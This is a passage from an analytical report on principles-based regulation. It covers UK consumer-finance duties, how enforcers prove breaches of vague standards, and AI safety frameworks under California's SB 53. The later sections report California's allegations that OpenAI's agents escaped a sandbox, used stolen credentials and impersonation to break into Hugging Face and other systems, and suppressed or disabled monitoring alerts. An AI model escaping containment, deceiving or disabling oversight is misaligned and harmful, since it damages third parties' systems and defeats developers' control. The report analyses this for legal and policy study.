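The 93 per cent and 13 per cent results came from different tests, so the fall between them may not mean that firms got worse. In 2007, according to the FSA, a firm needed resources, plans and processes to pass. In 2008 supervisors read the firm's internal reports and interviewed the people who used them. The FSA's *Treating customers fairly* (2008) reports that many firms had started late or had relabelled data they already collected. Some measured how quickly they answered complaints without checking whether the answers were fair.

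Only the third deadline was about how firms treated customers. In November 2008 the FSA (2008) announced that ordinary supervision would take over the assessments and that it would not publish a report on the results, so the programme ended without a public count of the firms that had delivered the intended outcomes. The FSA said the change would deliver the benefits sooner, though it was also moving supervisors to deal with the financial crisis.

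### "We are already doing it"

The best evidence on what happened inside firms comes from Sharon Gilad, a scholar of regulation who interviewed people in the industry between 2008 and 2010, mostly at large banks, building societies and insurers. In *Enlisting Commitment to Internal Compliance via Reframing and Delegation* (Gilad, 2010), she reports that the programme changed very little for three or four years. Compliance staff compared their firm's practices with the FSA's guidance and usually concluded that little needed to change.

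The main obstacle was managers' pride. They believed that their firms already treated customers fairly, and some resented the question. One chief executive asked how a firm that began in a back room could have grown so large without knowing how to treat its customers. Uncertainty about what the FSA wanted came up less often, and the few firms that acted early told Gilad that they had not found the duty especially ambiguous.

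The FSA then pushed harder, sending chief executives individual letters saying it was dissatisfied with their progress. After the 2008 review it asked to meet some firms' boards, and required some firms to hire auditors or consultants to help. It also cited Principle 6 more often when it fined firms. Gilad found that the share of such cases mentioning the Principle rose from zero in 2002 to 20 per cent in 2005, 58 per cent in 2006 and 67 per cent in 2007, then fell to 9 per cent by 2009.

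Firms acted at about the same time. Of the 22 whose timing Gilad could establish, two had a formal programme by 2005, four more started one in 2006, and fifteen waited until 2007 or 2008. One never saw the need. More guidance was also appearing in those years, so the timing alone doesn't prove that pressure caused the change. But the managers said it did. A project director at one bank recalled that people only "sat up and took notice" after the bank failed the March 2008 review.

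### Fairness in a spreadsheet

Once firms acted, they turned fairness into something they already knew how to do. Gilad (2012), in *How Firms Translate Regulatory Messages*, had enough detail on 16 firms to compare their changes:

- All 16 produced "management information". This was typically a spreadsheet with several indicators for each of the six outcomes, rated red, amber or green. Most of the data already existed.
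- All 16 trained their staff, with computer tests, posters, mugs and screen savers. One compliance officer saw the posters at a subsidiary and guessed at once that the FSA had visited.
- Eleven changed how they designed or reviewed products, mainly by asking customers for more feedback.
- Nine added measures of quality to employees' bonuses. None changed the commission structure for independent distributors who sold their products.

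The FSA had wanted senior managers to use the figures to find problems. Compliance staff instead presented the figures to colleagues as a way to prove to the FSA that the firm was fair. This was tactful, since nobody had to admit to treating customers badly, but it also gave firms a reason to keep most of their existing practices.

Many firms put marketing or customer service managers in charge, who were used to measuring satisfaction. An FSA official had warned in 2006 that satisfied consumers "may have been treated very unfairly", because customers often don't understand what they have bought. One interviewee was nevertheless reassured by a finding that 80 per cent of customers whose insurance claims had failed felt fairly treated. That finding is some evidence that the staff were polite, but it does not show that they were right to refuse the claims.

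*Beyond Endogeneity* (Gilad, 2014) argues that the regulator and business professionals defined the duty together, partly by disagreeing about it, whereas Edelman thought American employers had written the law for themselves. The 2008 review supports Gilad's argument, since the FSA rejected most firms' measures. But the FSA was more successful at changing what firms measured than what they sold.

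In a survey published in December 2008, 55 per cent of larger firms, those with their own FSA supervisor, agreed that the programme's benefits outweighed its costs. Gilad's interviewees named improvements such as learning why customers cancelled policies or complained. But the firms had not systematically compared costs and benefits, and they were judging the benefit to themselves.

### What the programme failed to stop

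Many of the firms Gilad studied were selling payment protection insurance throughout these years, which was supposed to cover a borrower's repayments after a misfortune such as losing a job. In the single-premium version, customers paid for the whole policy at the start and got almost nothing back if they repaid the loan early. Some customers felt they had to buy the insurance to get the loan, and others who had no job bought cover against unemployment.

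The FSA knew about the problem early and published research on it in 2005 and 2006. The Competition Commission, a separate regulator, reported on the market in January 2009. The main repayments to customers began in January 2011, the year the banks lost a court challenge over how they had to handle complaints. Firms had paid back about £38 billion by the time the scheme wound down, after the August 2019 deadline for complaints. Many of the policies were sold before Treating Customers Fairly began, so this total does not measure what the programme missed. But Gilad writes that the mis-selling continued alongside the programme until the Competition Commission banned it, and that the programme was unsuccessful in at least this respect.

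Principle 6 was broad enough to cover a policy that could never pay out. The way the FSA talked about fairness may partly explain why the principle didn't prevent such sales. In 16 speeches that officials gave between 2003 and 2008, Gilad counted 165 mentions of senior or top management and 97 of culture, but only 17 of mis-selling and six of product complexity. Officials also said that the FSA did not want to regulate products or prices. Word counts are a crude measure, but a bank could agree with everything the officials emphasised and still sell a bad policy.

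Firms' own measures were also poorly suited to finding this problem. Most people never claim on an insurance policy, so they may be satisfied with one that is worthless. The managers Gilad interviewed tended to treat mis-selling as something from the 1980s and 1990s, something other firms did, or an invention of the media.

Banks also had a financial reason to keep selling the insurance, because they in effect used it to make up for low interest rates on loans. A bank that stopped selling it would probably have had to advertise higher loan rates than its competitors, so even a well-meaning manager had a reason to wait until other banks stopped too. A ban on all firms at once removes that problem. Black's advice to put precise rules beneath principles seems right here, because a principle that each firm applied to itself had not changed the business model of the whole market.

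### The Consumer Duty

The FCA, which replaced the FSA in 2013, designed the Consumer Duty in three layers. The top layer is a new Principle 12, under which a firm must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Below it are three "cross-cutting" rules, which Pinsent Masons, a law firm, summarises as acting in good faith, avoiding foreseeable harm, and enabling and supporting customers to pursue their financial objectives. The bottom layer consists of four outcomes:

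| Outcome | What the firm has to consider |
|---|---|
| Products and services | Whether the product suits the people it is meant for |
| Price and value | Whether the price is reasonable for the benefits customers get |
| Consumer understanding | Whether customers have the information to make a proper choice, before and after they buy |
| Consumer support | Whether customers get help when they need it, for example to make a claim |

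These look a lot like the old six outcomes, but the FSA set those out in a policy paper, while the new ones are part of the FCA's binding rules. The Duty also covers price directly, which the FSA had avoided doing. The FCA does not set prices, but it can ask a firm to justify what it charges.

A firm also has to monitor its customers' outcomes, and its board must review a report on them at least once a year. This puts much more of the burden on firms to show results. The FCA's *Enforcement Watch 2* (2026) describes a fund manager that could not show it was giving customers fair value or actively monitoring their outcomes. At the FCA's invitation, the firm agreed to stop accepting new investors and taking fees from its funds. It later went into liquidation. The FCA is also investigating whether a small financial adviser failed to carry out or record assessments of fair value. Such a failure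 should be easier to establish than overcharging.

Guaranteed asset protection (GAP) insurance, sold with car finance, shows how outcomes-based duties can work. If a car is written off, the ordinary insurer pays only what it is worth by then, and GAP covers part of the driver's remaining loss. According to National Law Review, only 6 per cent of premiums was paid out in claims, and firms with 80 per cent of the market agreed to the FCA's request to pause sales. Payment protection insurance had also been an expensive extra sold with loans, but with GAP the regulator looked at what customers got for their money and had most sales paused without waiting for a ban.

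### What has changed for customers since 2023?

The FCA has published some large figures, but the Duty's share of the credit varies.

| Reported change | How far it is evidence for the Duty |
|---|---|
| Customers who pay for insurance monthly save an estimated £157 million a year | The FCA says it used the Duty's fair-value rules. This is the regulator's own estimate of its success. |
| About 270,000 motorists should receive £200 million after a review of how insurers valued vehicles | The FCA lists this among cases that used the Duty "or rules that work alongside it". |
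| Most of the GAP insurance market paused sales | The FCA was concerned about fair value, but insurers also have separate product rules. |
| A crypto firm dropped storage fees that could exceed £40,000 a year, and repaid customers | The FCA acted mainly under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, though it considers the Duty when deciding whether to act. |

The first figure comes from the FCA's review of the first year of its current strategy, and the last case comes from *The not-so-fine print* by Montgomery (2026), who writes for the FCA. *The not-so-fine print* also mentions an adviser who tried to charge a customer £800 for the time spent handling a complaint. The FCA considered this inconsistent with the Duty, but it also considered the contract term unfair under ordinary consumer law, so it would probably have objected in 2022, before the Duty took effect.

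It is harder to say whether customers in general are better off. The Duty applied to every retail firm at once, so there are no similar firms without it to compare them with. Lenders' charges also depend on their own borrowing costs, and travel insurance complaints rise when more flights are disrupted. The Duty applied to closed products, which firms no longer sell, a year later than to other products. A researcher could compare the two groups during that year, but old pensions and new credit cards differ in so many other ways that the result might show little about the Duty's effect.

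Complaints would be a natural measure, but the Financial Ombudsman Service told members of the House of Lords that it was too early to say whether the Duty had reduced complaints about home and travel insurance (Hughes (2026), in *FOS believes it is still 'too soon' to judge Consumer Duty impact*). Changes in complaint numbers would also be ambiguous, because the Duty requires firms to make complaining easier, so firms that comply successfully might receive more complaints for a while.

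The FCA's reviews show that some firms repeat old mistakes. In 2008 the FSA complained that firms confused process with outcomes. In July 2026 the FCA found that some firms' monitoring was not clearly focused on customers' outcomes or the risk of harm, according to Investment Week's *FCA flags weak customer outcome focus in firms' monitoring frameworks* (2026).

Other firms have made progress, including a credit card provider described in *What does 'fair value' look like in practice?* (Walters, 2026). It added up the cashback, foreign exchange savings and other benefits its customers received, and compared them with the fees and interest they paid. This comes much closer to measuring an outcome than a satisfaction survey does. Weaker firms relied on assumptions instead of customer data, or treated all their customers as one group, so they could miss the customers who paid the most and benefited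 the least.

### Too vague or too weak?

Firms complained about uncertainty under both programmes. An internal auditor at a bank told Gilad that in the first couple of years the bank was "trying to second guess what the end game might be". The Marketing Society's *'Treating Customers Fairly'* objected that the FSA spent no time on difficult questions of definition. The law firm Linklaters says in *Consumer Duty centre stage* that guidance is especially valuable under the Consumer Duty because firms have so much discretion over how to comply.

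In March 2026 the FCA responded by publishing examples of good and poor ways to help customers understand products. It said the examples did not create new requirements, but that firms should use them to assess their own approach (Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes good practice and areas for improvement* (2026)). Cautious compliance officers may see little difference between the two. The FCA has given smaller firms more useful guidance by telling them what they don't have to do. It has said that a focused set of indicators can be enough if they can show how they find and deal with harm (Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026)).

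The FCA is also trying to simplify its older rules. Its *Targeted Clarifications of Handbook Materials Instrument 2026* (2026), which its board made in June, adds a definition of the Duty and appears to withdraw a guide on the fair treatment of customers that dates from the FSA's programme. The FCA has also proposed rewriting its mortgage rules to fit the Duty, although lawyers told Law360 that this could lead home buyers into poor decisions and expose them to mis-selling. Removing a detailed rule saves firms work, but the customers it protected must then rely on the broad duty.

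Critics on the consumers' side worry more about whether anyone will enforce the Duty or be able to see its results. Taylor and Vlaev (2023), in research for the Fairbanking Foundation charity, asked for clear, comparable indicators so that customers could see how well each firm was doing. In September 2025 the consumer group Which? made a "super-complaint" about home and travel insurance, a formal complaint to a regulator that a market is significantly harming consumers. Which? would have had little reason to do this if it thought the Duty was already working in those markets.

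By July 2026 the FCA had 11 open investigations into possible breaches of the Duty, up from six in January. Three concern home and travel insurers, where the FCA had found delays, high rejection rates and wrong decisions in claims handling. In another, the FCA is examining whether a travel insurer "hollowed out" a policy by removing features. These insurance cases could help settle what fair value means. The FCA is also investigating allegations that a claims management company signed people up with forged signatures, but that case probably won't clarify fair value because forgery is wrong under any rules.

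By about the middle of 2026, almost three years after Principle 12 took effect, nobody had paid a fine for breaching it. Linklaters' *FCA enforcement all eyes on supervision* warns firms not to take this as a sign that the FCA is satisfied. The FCA prefers to intervene through supervision, and its joint head of enforcement, Therese Chambers, argues that this protects consumers faster. The FCA intervened 382 times in the last financial year, though not always under the Duty. It has also ordered about 30 outside expert reviews that refer to the Duty.

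Chambers has a good argument about speed, because stopping a firm from taking new customers helps people who would otherwise lose money during a long investigation. Such restrictions are a less convincing way to teach other firms what the Duty means. The FCA usually publishes voluntary restrictions on its register, but it may remove them once the firm has fixed the problem. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Enforcement Watch 2* (2026) also points out that users cannot search the register for firms that have had them. ASIC's deals with Australian banks had a similar drawback, since they settled individual cases without a court ruling on what fairness required.

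### Which conditions were different?

Of the six conditions, proof and access to information improved most between the programmes. Breaches should be easier to prove, because the Duty requires firms to assess value and monitor outcomes, and a missing or empty assessment is a failure officials can identify. The FCA also gets better information, at least from firms that carry out these checks properly. The public has gained less, because the annual reports go to firms' boards and nobody has to publish comparable results.

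Regulators and firms have come to agree slightly more on what the duties require. The rules now set out the outcomes and cover price in more detail, but some firms still mistake a well-run process for a good result. Trust has not obviously changed, since both regulators began by assuming that most firms meant well and asked firms to assess their own conduct.

The older programme was arguably stronger on fines. At the programme's peak, the FSA cited the duty to treat customers fairly in two-thirds of its fines on firms. The FCA relies more on restrictions, which can be devastating for a small company but may be harder to use against a large one. Its published examples of interventions and investigations under the Duty include no banks, although banks were the main sellers of payment protection insurance.

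Staffing is harder to compare. In 2008 the FSA lacked the resources to review every part of the largest groups, so it read their top-level reports on the whole business, then tested in detail the areas where it saw the greatest risk to customers. The financial crisis then took supervisors away from the programme just before its final deadline. The Duty is a permanent part of the rulebook, so it would stay in force through another crisis, but the FCA would still need enough staff to read and question firms' assessments.

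## How can an enforcer prove that a vague standard was broken?

Under the Consumer Duty, British firms have to record how they judged whether customers got fair value, so the FCA can sometimes prove a breach by showing that a firm has no such record. Breaches of most broad duties are harder to prove. If a firm took some precautions and thought them reasonable, the enforcer has to persuade a judge that they were not, and the judge may know very little about the business.

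### Four things to prove

In a contested case, an enforcer generally has to show:

1. what the standard required on the day of the alleged breach
2. that the firm could have known this beforehand, which lawyers call fair notice
3. what the firm actually did
4. that the firm was at fault, if the law makes fault part of the breach

Anyone, including the firm, can read what a bright-line rule requires. For example, Mercer Super had 30 days to report certain investigations to ASIC, and checking whether it met that deadline did not require an expert.

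The hardest part of proving that a firm broke a principle is usually establishing what the principle required at the time, which can change even if the wording doesn't. When the FSA fined Nationwide over the stolen laptop, it needed a date after which a careful building society should have known better. It chose one soon after its report on information security, and because Nationwide settled, the FSA never had to defend that choice before a tribunal.

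The facts can also be missing, as they were in the Australian case against HSBC about what senior managers knew. A company holds most of the evidence about its own decisions, and some decisions leave no record.

The wording of a duty determines how much fault an enforcer has to prove. The FSA found Citigroup careless but not reckless, and carelessness was enough because Principle 2 requires "due skill, care and diligence". If the Principle had banned only reckless trading, the same evidence would not have proved a breach.

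Hindsight makes it harder to judge a firm fairly, because the missing precaution looks obvious after a disaster. A fair enforcer therefore has to rely on what the firm knew, or should have known, beforehand.

### Can a standard be too vague to enforce?

Montana used a "reasonable and prudent" speed limit instead of a number before 1974 and again from 1995 to 1999. The standard failed because it did not give drivers fair notice. Such a standard can take account of the road, the time of day and the driver's experience, as Ford points out, but it leaves much to the judgement of whoever enforces it.

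A Montana officer stopped Rudy Stanko for driving at 85 miles an hour. The officer thought this was too fast for the road but did not say what speed would have been reasonable. In 1998 the Montana Supreme Court held that the speed limit was so vague that it violated the state constitution's guarantee of due process.

Courts often apply equally vague words, for example when they decide after a crash whether a driver took reasonable care. Montana, however, was punishing drivers who had not hurt anybody, so the case rested mostly on an officer's opinion of the right speed. A safety law that penalises a missing precaution before any disaster is open to the same complaint. But an AI developer has a better chance than a driver of finding out what the law expects, because it has lawyers, safety staff and months to plan a release.

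The AI company xAI sued California over its training-data law, AB 2013, claiming that the law was too vague and violated the First Amendment. According to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta replied that the law gave companies enough guidance about what they had to disclose.

Even if a broad duty is valid, a court can still ask whether the regulator explained it well enough to punish a particular firm. In Fox Hayes (2007), Britain's financial services tribunal pressed the FSA to say precisely what it had expected of a firm of solicitors that had approved investment promotions for overseas companies. The Court of Appeal later ruled largely in the FSA's favour. The case shows that a regulator should expect to be asked for such precision, but not that it must spell everything out.

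Firms have also argued that where a regulator has written specific rules, it can't use its principles to demand more. The British Bankers' Association made this argument about complaints over payment protection insurance, and the High Court rejected it in 2011. A bank that had followed every specific sales rule could therefore still owe a customer compensation for breaching a Principle. The case was about handling complaints, not fines, and a judge might require clearer notice before letting a regulator punish a firm on the same basis.

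These cases give firms less protection than the Montana ruling alone might suggest. A company is unlikely to defeat a duty just by arguing that it is broad. It has a better chance if it can show that it asked what the duty meant, acted on a sensible answer and was punished anyway.

### Where the missing detail comes from

Enforcers usually show what a vague standard requires by using expert evidence, the industry's normal practice and the firm's own documents. All three were available for the Citigroup trades. An expert on bond markets could have explained why such large and sudden sales were likely to disrupt the market. Normal practice was to enter orders one at a time. The firm's documents could have shown that the traders built a larger position than a senior manager had approved.

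The approved limit is probably the most persuasive of the three, because the bank could hardly call its own manager's figure unreasonable. If the enforcer relies on an expert's opinion, the bank can hire an expert who disagrees, and a judge who doesn't know the field may struggle to choose between them.

Industry practice is useful evidence only if the industry is reasonably careful. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of the tug *T.J. Hooper* and a second tug responsible for barges that sank in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court reasoned that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

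The same reasoning could apply to frontier AI. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and they compete to release them quickly. If none of them isolates its test systems properly, a developer can truthfully say that it met the industry's standard, even though that standard may be too low. However, AI developers may not have adopted some safeguards because nobody yet knows how to build them, whereas the tug owners could have bought radios in a shop.

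A firm's own documents can be misleading too. A company may set itself a stricter rule than the law requires, and breaking that rule does not prove it was careless. This was the problem with the FSA's case against Deutsche Bank. Internal warnings pose a similar problem, because a company that encourages its engineers to report every concern will have more embarrassing emails than one that doesn't.

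### When the developer writes the standard

SB 53 makes a large developer's published safety framework binding on that developer, not just usable as evidence, so what the state has to prove depends heavily on how the developer worded its promises. The promises in this table are invented.

| Promise in the framework | What the state would have to show |
|---|---|
| "An outside company will test each model for hacking ability for at least 200 hours before release." | The release date and the hours of testing |
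| "We will not connect a model to the internet during testing if it has reached our High level." | That the model had reached the level, and that it was connected |
| "We will apply safeguards appropriate to the risk." | What the risk was, which safeguards were appropriate, and that the company's fell short |
| "We aim to follow emerging best practice." | That the company did not really have this aim |

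The state could prove a breach of the 200-hour promise with little more than a calendar and test records. Proving a breach of the promise of "appropriate" safeguards would again require experts and arguments about industry practice. The last promise is almost unenforceable as a commitment, so the state would do better to argue that the promise misled the public.

The promise about internet access contains a clear ban, but the ban applies only once a model reaches the High level, and the developer usually decides when that has happened. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 was about a condition like this. To prove a breach, California would first have had to establish whether the extra safeguards depended on long-range autonomy. If they did, it would also have had to prove that the model had this ability, which OpenAI itself could not definitively measure.

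Fair notice should be a weaker defence for a company accused of breaking its own SB 53 framework than for one accused of breaking an ordinary law, because the company wrote the framework itself. It could still argue that a sentence had two plausible meanings and that it followed one of them. Courts usually interpret unclear contracts against the drafter, which here is the company, but they also tend to interpret unclear penalty laws in favour of the defendant. The framework has something in common with both, so a judge could reasonably rule either way.

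A developer can't avoid the problem by publishing a framework that promises nothing, because SB 53 requires the framework to describe an approach to ten topics, and the Attorney General can sue if it doesn't. But he would then have to prove that a few vague paragraphs do not "describe" an approach, and "describe" is itself a vague standard. New York's requirement to describe each topic "in detail" should make this somewhat easier to prove.

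### What happens when the framework changes

Because a developer can revise its framework, an enforcer has to establish which version applied on the day. SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days to publish a material change, along with its reasons. Suppose a model fails a test on 1 March that the framework says it must pass before release:

- On 3 March the company removes the test from its framework.
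- On 4 March it releases the model.
- On 2 April it publishes the new framework and a justification for the change.

For almost a month, anybody reading the company's website would think it had broken its promise. The company would answer that it had complied with the framework in force on 4 March and had published the change in time. The state could argue that a company should be held to the version the public could read, and that leaving the old version online broke SB 53's separate ban on misleading statements.

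A late change still leaves evidence, because the company has to publish its reason, and a change made two days after a failed test would be hard to explain as routine maintenance. But a bad motive for changing the framework is not in itself a breach. If the company's reason is honest and the new version covers all ten topics, the state may have no case under the act, even if the change was unwise.

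Changing a framework after a breach should not cancel the breach, just as a driver can't escape a fine because the state later raises the speed limit. Courts are often reluctant to treat later repairs as proof of earlier fault, since that would punish companies for making things safer. Tightening a framework after an accident therefore may not prove that the old version was inadequate, even though it looks like an admission. The new version does bind the company from then on, which gives its lawyers a reason to put ambitious plans in a blog post instead, where they would violate SB 53 only if they were misleading.

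### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its AI agents had escaped from a sandbox, a testing environment that is supposed to be isolated, and broken into Hugging Face. The company said the agent had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

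The complaint that the California Department of Justice filed on 16 November alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents working together. According to the state, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

OpenAI had therefore already conceded that its models got out, so the state does not have to prove it. The dispute is about what the company knew beforehand and whether it took enough care. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. The difference matters a lot for proving fault, because ignoring a warning is a choice, while missing one may only reflect poor monitoring.

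In the complaint, Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's agents were later found to have gained unauthorised access to foreign government databases of health information and administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. He writes that the company recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A brief lapse that harmed nobody and a two-day attack on another company could each count as one loss of control, so the number doesn't show how serious the incidents were.

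These are all allegations. The state makes its claims "based on information and belief", a standard phrase for things a plaintiff believes but has not yet proved.

### What does California have to prove?

*Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, summarizes the complaint. The claims fall under California's unfair competition law and its law on public nuisance, meaning a harm to the public at large. The last column of the table is based on the allegations and is not a full statement of California law.

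| Claim | What Bonta alleges | What he would need to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its models, and its agents got into other systems through impersonation and stolen or false credentials | What OpenAI told people and why it was misleading; that the agents' deception counts as the company's |
| Unfairness | OpenAI developed highly capable models without safeguards to match the risk | What safeguards the risk called for, and that OpenAI's fell short |
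| Public nuisance | The break-ins obstructed the free use of property, and unsafe testing still endangers people and businesses with connected devices | That OpenAI's practices caused the break-ins, and that the danger continues |

The unfairness claim depends most on a vague standard. "Safeguards to match the risk" is no more exact than "reasonable and prudent", and the state will probably need experts to say what a competent developer would have done in July 2026.

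The claim about public statements may be easier to prove, because a judge can compare what the company said with what it did. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight. If it did, records showing that nobody was watching for days would be strong evidence that the statement was false. A promise of constant oversight is much easier to disprove than a statement that the company "monitors" its models, which could be true even if the monitoring was bad.

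The claim about the agents' own deception is more unusual, because it treats a program's use of a stolen password as fraud by the company that ran it. At a press conference, Bonta rejected the idea of passing the blame to machines, according to Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*. He seems right about responsibility, since OpenAI built the agents and chose where to run them. It is less obvious that the company itself deceived anyone if no employee knew what the agents were doing.

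The state also alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while it trains and tests its models. This may be less serious than it sounds, because a refusal reveals little about what a model could do, so testers measuring its dangers often have to switch off the protections that make it refuse. But safety then depends much more on the sandbox, and the state's better argument is that a company testing an unprotected model needed a stronger sandbox.

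### OpenAI's words as evidence

Bonta relies heavily on what OpenAI has said about itself. He alleges that the company has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which would help show that it could have foreseen one. He also quotes current and former employees who warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control".

General warnings about a danger show that the people who gave them knew it existed, but don't prove that they were careless in a particular case. To prove that, the state needs evidence about this sandbox and these models, such as a report of the flaw that the agents used or an alert that somebody closed without reading.

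Some of the evidence postdates the attack. Boone reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. It also cites research the company published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Neither can show what OpenAI knew in July. They are more relevant to the nuisance claim, because they suggest that the danger remains.

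If enforcers use a company's disclosures against it, every developer's lawyers could become more cautious about publishing such findings. But a court could hardly ignore the disclosures, and a company that tells the public its systems are safe can't expect its less reassuring reports to be kept out of evidence.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If the state can show that staff ignored a specific requirement in those policies, it can avoid much of the argument about what was reasonable. Policies that only call for suitable precautions will add little to its case. It also matters whether these were private instructions to staff or commitments in the published safety framework, because SB 53 makes only the framework binding.

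### Why not use SB 53?

SB 53 does not seem to be among the state's claims. Vinyas does not list the act among the alleged violations, and the complaint's title page does not cite it.

The gap in SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident explains only part of this. If the attack did not meet the definition, OpenAI had no duty under that part of the act to report it. But failing to follow a safety framework is a separate violation that doesn't require an incident. Bonta could in principle have argued that OpenAI broke its framework by testing these models as it did.

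To do so, he might have had to prove that the models had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, as the company's critics argued in July. He would then have had to argue a technical question about a category that OpenAI had defined. Under the older laws, the state can argue that the testing was unsafe whatever level the models had reached.

The older laws also offer different remedies. The state wants an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, repayment of money that OpenAI gained through unfair competition, and its profits from those practices. It is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe only $200,000, so the orders matter far more unless the court counts violations differently.

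These reasons are inferences, because in the remarks that Wells reports, Bonta talked about responsibility, not his choice of statute. He summed up the law as "Don't do things that can hurt people without proper safeguards in place". This is hard to dispute as a moral rule, but it doesn't define "proper", as OpenAI's lawyers will presumably point out.

The choice has a drawback for other companies. A ruling on SB 53 would show developers how courts interpret safety frameworks, while a ruling on unfairness or nuisance may show only whether OpenAI's testing was acceptable in July 2026. An unfairness or nuisance ruling could, however, affect companies that SB 53 doesn't cover, including any that keep all their models below the computing threshold.

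### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had, since the attack, published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. He also said it had dealt constructively with the Attorney General's office. Bonta denies this and accuses the company of obstructing his investigation.

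OpenAI's complaint about being singled out resembles the objection to Montana's speed limit, that a vague law lets officials choose whom to punish. The complaint would be more persuasive if OpenAI could point to a rival that did the same thing and that California left alone. The nonprofit groups' lawsuit also names several rivals, but it is a private case, so it does not show that the state treats them all alike.

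Pusateri's point about other labs is also an argument from industry practice, and it could help either side. If every careful developer has lost control of an agent, perhaps no reasonable precaution would have prevented it. But if every developer knew that agents could misbehave in this way, OpenAI can't easily say that the attack was unforeseeable. A court can also find a common practice inadequate, as one did in the *T.J. Hooper* case.

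The improvements since July may matter more to the remedy than to liability. A judge who believes that OpenAI has fixed its testing has less reason to order changes, so the state will want to show that the problem persists.

California will also have to say what it wants changed. Vinyas describes the requested orders as somewhat underspecified. Other states that have sued OpenAI have asked for more specific measures, ranging from disclosure of incidents to a halt on evaluating or developing new models until outside experts have verified the safeguards. An order to test models "safely" would repeat the vague standard, so California would have to prove again what the word required the next time an agent escaped.

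## Do the enforcers of AI laws have enough staff and expertise?

If a judge ordered OpenAI to test its models "safely", whoever checked its compliance would need to know what safe testing looks like. An official who reads a developer's safety framework needs the same knowledge. Most of the bodies that enforce AI laws are new and small. The European Union's AI safety unit has about 40 people, and New York's oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026.

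### Why principles do not save staff

Applying a duty of "reasonable care" takes more skill than checking a list, because an official has to decide which dangers the model posed and whether the developer had good reasons for rejecting other precautions. The developer's staff know the model better than any official, and they will have prepared their answer. The official can reuse little of the work on one case, because the next developer will have a different model and different reasons.

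Regulating by principles may take more staff than regulating by detailed rules. Ford cites Black's point that a regulator using principles can leave the details to firms but can't manage with fewer people, because it may have to question firms intensively about particular problems. Staff who are used to detailed rules also need time and training to work this way. Ford adds that bringing a case on a principle alone takes "confidence and fortitude".

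Schuett and colleagues assume that AI regulators have limited expertise but still recommend principles, partly because they think officials are better placed to judge a company's practices than to write detailed rules. This is plausible, since finding a weakness in a plan is usually easier than writing one. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an official did not need to know how to measure a model's autonomy to ask why OpenAI had been cautious about the model's uncertain cybersecurity ability but not its uncertain autonomy. But if OpenAI had replied that its autonomy tests were more reliable than its cybersecurity tests, the official would have needed a colleague who could tell whether that was true.

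### Too few people to watch the banks

The FSA's Major Retail Groups Division lost about twenty staff between 2004 and 2008, according to Ford, without a matching cut in its work. The division was responsible for bringing in Basel II, a new set of international rules on bank capital, and for Treating Customers Fairly, as well as for routine assessments of each firm's risks.

After Northern Rock failed in 2007, the FSA's internal auditors reviewed its supervision of the bank. They found that the team had too few supervisors, extraordinarily high turnover, and very little direct contact with the bank's executives. FSA supervisors had also failed to ensure they had a complete picture of the bank's problems. These failings are especially harmful in principles-based regulation because it relies on discussion with firms. A regulator can't do much with a bank it rarely talks to, and a new supervisor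 can't notice that the managers' explanation has changed since last year.

The loss of twenty people is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the division, and some of them may have left after the bank failed. The FSA also seems to have identified the danger in its secret exercises of 2004. If so, it had too few people in regular contact with the bank to act on what it knew.

The seven SEC officials who oversaw five large investment banks had no executive director. They completed no inspections in the eighteen months before Bear Stearns, one of the five banks, collapsed in 2008, and they approved changes to capital requirements before finishing full inspections. The banks calculated their own capital needs, so inspections were the main way to check whether the results made sense.

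More staff alone might not have been enough for the SEC to catch the fraud of Bernard Madoff, a financier who paid existing investors with new investors' money. The SEC examined his business, but its own inquiry later found that the staff assigned to him were inexperienced or had the wrong skills, did not verify information and failed to respond to warning signs.

The FSA responded to Northern Rock's collapse by setting a minimum number of supervisors for each of the most important firms and hiring specialists who could examine banks' risk models. One commentator said it would now be pursuing "the same PhD rocket scientists the banks are chasing". Ford concedes that this may seem odd, since the banks' own quantitative experts had made the crisis much worse, but she argues that banks will keep using such models and that a regulator unable to challenge them can't take part in discussions about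 them. Regulators therefore need expertise, but a regulator that hired the same experts and shared the banks' assumptions would probably have made the same mistakes.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand had a similar failure in house building. On 1 January 1993, it replaced its prescriptive building standards with a performance-based code, an example of outcomes-based regulation. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* explains that the government wanted more innovation and efficiency in construction. The industry had also lobbied hard for the change to cut costs and red tape, according to the trade magazine *Building*.

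According to Building, 89,000 homes built between 1992 and 2002 leaked and rotted, a quarter of all new homes. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012) cite a PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate that the financial liability was 11.3 billion New Zealand dollars. Other estimates, which count more homes, are two or three times as high.

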